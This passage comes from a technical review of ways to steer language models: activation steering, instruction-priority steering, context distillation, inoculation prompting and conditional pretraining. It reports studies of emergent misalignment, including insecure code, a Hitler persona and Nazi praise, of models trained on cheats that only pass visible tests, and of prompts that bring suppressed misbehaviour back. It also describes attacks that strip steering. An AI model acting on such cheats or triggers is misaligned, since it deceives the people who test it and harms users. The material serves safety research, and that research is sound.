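Folding the steering into W gives results identical to applying it during generation and adds no computation per query. This only works for steering that scales what is already in the activations. The basic form of steering adds a constant vector to the activations, which can't be folded into W in this way.

The edit cut the average answer of five models from 108 tokens to 61. Glass and colleagues then gave the models further training that was not aimed at undoing the edit, and measured how much of the effect remained, using the same ratio as persistence. After reinforcement learning, the average was 1.03, so the models had kept all of the effect. After fine-tuning on example answers, the average was 0.73, but the three Llama models kept the whole effect and another model, SOLAR, lost it entirely. A second edit, to a safety behaviour, faded more because the fine-tuning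 data contained examples that contradicted it.

In every case, further training reversed less than 1% of the edit. The models that went back to long answers did so through other changes. An intact edit therefore doesn't guarantee that the behaviour is intact, and developers have to test the behaviour again after each round of training. Glass and colleagues recommend steering at inference where possible, since developers can recompute the vector after each round.

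### Steering instruction priority

A model should follow its system prompt when a user's message contradicts it, and developers usually train for this. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tries to get the same behaviour by intervening at each query. As a model reads a prompt, it stores numbers for every token, called values, which it uses when writing the answer. The paper's method, V-Steer, rescales some of these values rather than adding a trait vector. It finds the parts of the model where the user's conflicting instruction influences the first word of the answer more than the system's does. In those parts, it multiplies the stored values of the system instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's instruction by 0.25, once, before the answer begins.

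On a test of directly conflicting instructions, models followed the system prompt less than 18% of the time without help and 70% to 92% of the time with V-Steer. Adding a sentence to the prompt that stressed the instruction's importance raised the figure to 32% at most. On a broader test, Zeng and colleagues compared V-Steer with HieraCRO, a method that trains the model:

| Model | Trained (HieraCRO) | Best V-Steer version |
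|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65.2 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.5 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8 | 37.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.5 | 47.6 |

V-Steer leads by at most 1.7 points on three of the four models, which is best read as a tie. On this test's safety questions, other trained models outscored V-Steer by 10 points for the Llama model and 15 for the smallest Qwen.

V-Steer barely slows generation, at 10.4 milliseconds per token against 10.3 without it. Unlike a trained model, it requires the conflicting parts of the prompt to be marked. A crude version that boosts the whole system message and suppresses the whole user message lowered the Llama model's MMLU score by 8.5 points. With milder suppression, the score fell by only 1.9 points, and the model still followed the system prompt in 61% of conflicts, up from 7%. A developer can adjust the suppression by changing one number, which is V-Steer's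 main advantage over training when the two perform about equally.

### One steered token

Ordinary steering changes the activations at every token the model writes. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered only the last token of the prompt. They tested this on four models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights and five tasks, including refusing harmful requests, writing politely and putting the final answer to a mathematics problem in a particular format.

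Steering a single token often kept much of the effect of steering throughout, with less damage to the models' general ability. In one example, the model's first word after the steered token was "Sorry", and it went on to refuse the request without further steering. Brief steering also worked on the formatting tasks, which are a harder test because the format matters only at the end, after the model has reasoned through the problem. Steering for longer gave slightly more control but reduced general ability more.

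An inference-time control can therefore keep affecting a response after it is switched off. This could be because an opening word such as "Sorry" makes a refusal the natural continuation, even after steering stops. It could also be because the steered token's altered activations stay in memory until the response ends, and later tokens can draw on them directly. Zhu and Zhu did not separate these two explanations. One way to do so would be to give an unsteered model the opening words of a steered response and let it continue. If it continued in the same way, the text alone would be enough to sustain the effect, which could then carry over into later turns of the conversation.

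## Prompts that are present in training and absent in use

A developer can measure how much a model's behaviour depends on its system prompt by testing the same weights with and without the prompt. Anthropic does this for its Claude models and publishes both scores in the system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks that accompanies each release. The table combines results from the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and the June card for Sonnet 5. For both models, the system prompt was a near-final version of the one in the Claude app, and Anthropic switched off its other safeguards.

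| Test | Model | No prompt | With prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests handled safely | Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless requests refused | Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Child-safety conversations handled well | Fable 5.1 | 84% | 100% |
| Child-safety conversations handled well | Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 85% |
| Self-harm conversations handled well | Sonnet 5 | 63% | 90% |
| Self-harm conversations handled well | Fable 5 | 58% | 96% |

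The persistence of the prompt's effect in the first row is

(94.67 − 94.67) / (99.53 − 94.67) = 0

As with any pure inference-time control, the result is 0 in every row, but the cards show how much disappears with the prompt. Fable 5.1 mishandled 0.47% of harmful requests with the prompt and 5.33% without it, although Anthropic grades this test strictly and counted some answers that discouraged drug use but included practical detail. For Sonnet 4.6, the prompt seems to have made child-safety conversations worse. Anthropic observed that its prompt was sometimes more permissive towards fiction, which may be the reason.

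System prompts can also cause faults that a test of the target behaviour would miss. In *FIGS* (2026), a prompt to put accuracy first made eight recent models less sycophantic. But they also failed more often at what the paper calls calibrated validation, so the prompt replaced some flattery with paternalism.

A prompt's effect can also pass into a later model's weights, but Anthropic's scores don't show this happening between June and September. The card for Fable 5 reported weaknesses on self-harm and child safety, which Anthropic largely dealt with by updating the prompt in its app. Without a prompt, Fable 5 handled 88% of child-safety conversations well and Fable 5.1 handled 84%, a difference within the margin of error. Developers who use the programming interface don't get the app's prompt, so Anthropic encourages them to write their own safety instructions. Anthropic also runs its tests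 of suicide conversations without the system prompt, to get "a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies".

### Context distillation

Context distillation, which Askell and colleagues introduced in 2021, moves a prompt's effect into the weights. In its original form, a teacher model answers questions with the prompt in place, and a student model learns to produce the same answers without it. Maiya and colleagues used a related method to train their personas.

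The student in that version only ever sees the teacher's answers, so it gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, have the student write the answers instead:

1. The student answers a question x without the prompt c.
2. The teacher, by default a frozen copy of the same model, reads the prompt, the question and the student's answer. At each token it computes how likely it would have made each possible next token.
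3. The training program adjusts the student's weights so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's.

The quantity that training reduces is the KL divergence between the two models, averaged over the tokens of the student's answer y:

loss = average over t of KL( p(· | x, y₍<t₎; θ) ‖ p(· | c, x, y₍<t₎; θ_T) )

Here y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before token t, and θ_T are the teacher's weights. Only the teacher's term contains c. If the loss were zero, the student without the prompt would behave exactly like the teacher with it.

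Ye and colleagues tried this with two kinds of system prompt, one for medical exam questions and one for recognising hateful or harmful text. Their accuracy figures allow a calculation of persistence, with the distilled model's score as the behaviour after removal:

| Model and prompt | Original, no prompt | Original, with prompt | Distilled, no prompt | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 68.4% | 72.2% | 76.7% | 2.2 |
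| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 59.4% | 66.4% | 76.3% | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 46.4% | 52.6% | 62.3% | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety | 70.7% | 75.3% | 79.6% | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, safety | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.1% | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety | 69.1% | 72.7% | 78.1% | 2.5 |

Every value is above 1, so the distilled models improved by more than the prompt had improved the originals. Some of the gain must come from the training itself, in which the student practised on thousands of questions of the same type as the test. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) supports this reading. In its mathematics experiments, the teacher's context was meant to contain the solution to each problem. Students still improved substantially when the solutions were shuffled so that the context did not contain the right one, and in some settings shuffled solutions worked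 better than correct ones. A developer who wants to know what a prompt contributed should therefore distil an irrelevant prompt in the same way and subtract that gain.

The training is short. Ye and colleagues used 50 steps of 128 questions, with answers of at most 512 tokens, so the student wrote no more than about 3.3 million tokens. Distilling hints for the puzzle game Sokoban into a model with 4 billion weights raised its win rate without the hints from 9.4% to 53.9%. Its score on a general test of following instructions changed little, from 82.8 to 82.4. Distillation saves processing the prompt at each query, but a company that rewrites its prompt every few weeks would have to repeat the distillation and the safety tests each time.

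### Putting the prompt back

A company might distil its system prompt into a model and also leave the prompt in the product as a precaution. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Returns* that this often lowers accuracy. They distilled prompts in 14 set-ups covering medical questions, harmful text, games and mathematics, and then gave the prompt back to the finished student. In eight set-ups, accuracy fell, and the student got questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the prompt. In the other six, the prompt either still helped, which suggests that the student had not fully absorbed it, or made little difference.

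The loss function explains why this can happen. It compares the student without the prompt to the teacher with it, so nothing in training controls what the student does when the prompt is present. Wang and colleagues added a second term:

loss = distillation loss + β · KL( p(· | x; θ) ‖ p(· | x, c; θ) )

The new term penalises any difference between the student's behaviour with and without the prompt. The researchers hold the behaviour without the prompt fixed while computing the update, so the term changes only how the student behaves with the prompt. The term requires one extra pass through the model per training step. With it, the prompt did less harm in 12 of the 14 set-ups, and the share of correct answers that the prompt overturned fell by an average of 7.2 percentage points.

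On average, the prompt changes the probability of any outcome, such as a correct answer, by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the average value of the new term. If training reduces KL to 0.02, restoring the prompt changes the probability of a correct answer by at most 0.1 on average.

Leaving the prompt in the student's input during training has a very different result. *P^2O* (2026) compared the two arrangements on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The version trained with an auxiliary prompt in its input came to depend on the prompt and did not apply what it had learned to questions without it. This dependence is a defect when teaching a useful skill, but it can help a developer keep an unwanted trait from appearing when the prompt is absent.

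### Inoculation prompting

Models often learn unwanted traits from training data along with the wanted ones. Examples of working code may contain cheats, and friendly conversations may contain flattery. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait. When the developer removes the instruction after training, the trait mostly disappears. Two teams published the method under that name in October 2025.

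In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems, with half of the answers in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered unrelated chat messages in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. They repeated the training with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" added to the Spanish examples only. When tested without a system prompt, the new model answered in French and never in Spanish. Adding the equivalent prompt to the French examples instead had the opposite result.

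In another test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with the Spanish prompt, models wrote in English and still often used capitals, although GPT-4.1 learned the capitals less well than when it was trained without the prompt.

The more serious use of these prompts is to reduce emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause this. The general misbehaviour almost disappeared in normal use, without the prompt, but the models still wrote insecure code, which the prompt had not described.

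Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in the other paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on cheating. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on Python problems whose solutions just returned the answer that the visible test expected. The added instruction asked for code that would pass that test and fail on other inputs. They then asked the model for ordinary solutions and checked these against the visible test and two hidden ones. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct solutions more often than before training, even though every training example was a cheat. It had apparently learned to follow instructions and write valid Python without learning to cheat.

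Tan and colleagues suggest that inoculation works by making the trait unsurprising. Fine-tuning changes a model most where the training text is least expected. Suppose that a single choice between tokens decides whether the trait appears, and that the model gives the trait a probability p. Each example that shows the trait then raises the model's score for that choice by an amount proportional to

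1 − p

If the trait is unusual and the model gives it probability p = 0.01, the push toward it is 0.99. If the prompt has already raised p to 0.9, the push is only 0.1. The weights therefore change less, so less carries over into conversations without the prompt. Preventative steering relies on similar reasoning, but a vector supplies the trait instead of a prompt.

Several results fit this explanation. A prompt about writing code that did not mention errors gave no protection against the insecure-code data. Tan and colleagues also taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish, and afterwards "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A second invented persona, Alice, who wrote in capitals, worked less well. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that brought out a trait more strongly before training tended to protect against it better, with correlations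 between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. In a fifth setting, none of the instructions brought out any cheating before training, so this could not be used to predict which would work.

Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. In a test on flattery, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected a small Gemma model well, but the same sentence beginning with "Respond" protected it much less. A developer therefore has to test each instruction with a separate training run, even if it looks sensible.

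### Prompts that bring the trait back

Inoculation doesn't remove what the examples taught. Tan and colleagues found that other system prompts could still bring out the misbehaviour. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Asked for its name in the format those 90 answers shared, the model said Hitler 31% of the time. They then repeated the training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, four of the ten models never gave that name and three gave it in at most 1% of answers.

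When the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, nearly 100% of answers named Hitler, far more than without inoculation. In some of the models, "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought back the persona, as did "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the training prompt. Results varied widely between training runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, only close copies of that prompt revived the persona.

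In the insecure-code case, the triggers included innocent instructions, such as an instruction to be honest. The rate of bad answers was especially high under a prompt instructing the model not to be afraid to offend politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post. That wording closely resembles the lines xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025. GPT-4.1 gave no such answers to the same prompts before the fine-tuning.

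A test without a system prompt can therefore make a model look safer than it is. Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness without inoculation, when they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25% of the time when a system prompt told it to format its answers like Python code.

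Comparing a model's internal activations under different prompts helps to predict which prompts will act as triggers. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the closer a prompt's activations were to those under the inoculation prompt, the more of the suppressed behaviour it brought back. Similarity in activations predicted this better than similarity in wording. That would explain how a prompt with the opposite meaning can be a trigger, if the two prompts produce similar activations.

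*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word as the inoculation signal, in a training stage between pretraining and post-training. An invented word should not appear by accident in ordinary prompts. But every test prompt that resembled the training prompts increased misbehaviour, and replacing the invented word with English synonyms often restored some of the misbehaviour.

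Training a model on answers it wrote itself can reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt asking for them. After training on its own answers, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time under the exact training prompt, and never under similar or opposite prompts. After training on another model's answers, the figure under the exact prompt was 21.6%. Training on self-written answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including the reasoning that led to each answer also reduced the misbehaviour but did not end it. Commercial reinforcement learning probably meets both conditions, because models train on their own answers and reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in that kind of training, and that it substantially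 reduced emergent misalignment.

A third remedy resembles the extra term that Wang and colleagues added to context distillation. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) collects an inoculated model's answers without the inoculation prompt, then trains the model to give the same answers when the prompt is present. Restoring the prompt should then no longer restore the behaviour. The method covers only the prompts that the developer thinks to include.

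### When a trait stays with its prompt, and when it spreads

With inoculation, a trait that a model learns under one prompt mostly does not appear without that prompt. OpenAI's creature words, however, spread from answers under the Nerdy prompt to ordinary conversations. No experiment has compared the two cases directly, but the evidence suggests several conditions that might affect whether a trait spreads.

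An inoculation prompt has to call for the trait itself. Nerdy's prompt called for playfulness, not goblins, so it was more like the prompts that failed as inoculations than the ones that worked.

Reinforcement learning adds a complication, because a reward acts only on answers that the model happens to produce, whereas written examples show the trait every time. With the same simplified choice as before, and a reward R for answers that show the trait and none for the others, the average push is

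R · p · (1 − p)

This is about 0.02R when p = 0.02, 0.25R when p = 0.5 and 0.09R when p = 0.9. So a prompt that makes a rare trait fairly common, but not nearly certain, could speed up learning at first. Inoculating a model during reinforcement learning would need a prompt strong enough to leave almost nothing to learn. Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues tested only learning from examples, so their results don't show whether this holds for reinforcement learning.

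The model's earlier habits also affect whether training spreads to other prompts. In Zhao and colleagues' goblin experiment, the effects of persona training spread only when the model already had the habit.

A trait can also leak when a developer inoculates only the bad examples, because the filter used to find them may miss some, and those teach the trait under an ordinary prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) deliberately introduced filter errors in six set-ups. Missed bad examples made the trait leak into other prompts at every error rate, and the leak got worse as more were missed. Adding the inoculation prompt where it wasn't needed made comparatively little difference, so it is better for the filter to flag too many examples than too few. The creature words in OpenAI's reused answers could also have spread through examples that lacked an inoculation prompt.

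Finally, the prompts in use may resemble the training prompt. A chatbot's personality prompts likely share much of their wording and format, so one could easily trigger behavior trained with another.

One experiment could test the first condition separately from the others. It would train two copies of a model with the same reward for creature words, one under a prompt asking for playful language and the other under a prompt asking for goblins in every answer. Comparing how often each copy mentions goblins afterwards, with no prompt and with several unrelated prompts, would show whether naming the trait in the training prompt confines it to that prompt.

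### Conditional pretraining

A developer may also want a signal that the model follows reliably and that can change with every query. Conditional pretraining trains the model to respond to such a signal from the start. In an early version from 2023, researchers labelled pieces of pretraining text as good or bad so that they could later ask the model for the good kind. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) extended this from one label to 844 in Mancelle-3B, a model with about 3 billion weights.

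Their starting point is that an ordinary language model has to guess what kind of text it is continuing. Suppose that its training text came from Wikipedia and Reddit, and let f be the source. The probability of the next token is then

p(token | context) = Σ p(token | context, f) · p(f | context), summed over the sources f

A word might have a probability of 0.001 in Wikipedia's style and 0.1 in Reddit's. If the model assigns a 5% probability to the text being from Reddit, the word's probability is about 0.006. A user who adds a few Reddit-like sentences might raise the 5% to 90%, and the word's probability to 0.09, so whoever writes the context controls the model's estimate of the source. If the developer supplies f directly, the second factor drops out, and in this simple case the word's probability stays at 0.001 whatever the user writes.

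Castillo and colleagues built their signal in several stages:

1. They ran an existing model, Gemma 3, over each short segment of the training text. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into many more specific features, recorded which features were active.
2. They discarded poor features and merged similar ones, which reduced 65,536 features to 844 groups, each with a description in plain English.
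3. During pretraining, the model predicted each segment with a list of some of its active and inactive groups available. The researchers also spliced documents together so that the earlier text was a less useful guide and the model had to rely on the list.

A separate encoder processes the list. The part of the network that writes text can use the encoder's output but can't change it, so a user's message can't rewrite the signal directly. In use, the model predicts which groups should be active in the next segment, and the developer can push that prediction towards a chosen concept. If the developer stops, the model goes back to its own predictions. Any one setting therefore has a persistence of about 0, but the model's tendency to follow the signal is stored in the weights.

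To test the signal, the researchers steered models towards 50 concepts and let an attacker append text to each request to remove the concept without spoiling the answer. When another language model proposed and refined this text, Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its score for showing the concept, or 88% when the steering came from a one-sentence description. Two stronger models that received the concept in a prompt kept 26% and 19%. A second attacker, trained with reinforcement learning, defeated the steering for two of 37 concepts in Mancelle-3B and for up to 95% of concepts in the comparison models.

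Part of this advantage is available without conditional pretraining. The researchers also fine-tuned Pythia, an older model of similar size, to follow a concept in its prompt, and it kept 85% of its score under the first attack. The gap was much wider under the second attack, which defeated the steering for 21 of 47 concepts. The separate channel gave little protection against an attacker who could change the model's internal activity. Such changes weakened it about as much as they weakened ordinary steering. Anyone who downloads the weights can make them, or set the signal as they like.

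Mancelle-3B is a weak model by current standards. It scored 35.0% on a subset of MMLU, compared with 38.6% for Pythia and 57.0% for a Qwen model trained on more than 20 times as much text. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap with Pythia to having repeated their data nearly ten times, which they did because labelling takes a lot of computing and the labels take up a lot of storage. The labelled dataset takes up 2.7 terabytes when compressed, and producing it needed 5% to 10% of the computing budget. Labelling enough text to avoid repetition would have taken about half as much computing as the pretraining.

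A developer also has to choose the controls before pretraining starts. Those controls can be applied at the next query, but adding a new one means labelling the text and training the model again. Castillo and colleagues call this pre-committing, and it is why they used a broad vocabulary taken from another model instead of a few hand-picked labels. By combining the vocabulary's 844 groups, a developer can describe many concepts that nobody had in mind beforehand. For new concepts, however, the settings that the system produced from a one-sentence description had a similarity of only 0.41 to the settings that the researchers fitted from examples, where 1 would be a perfect match.
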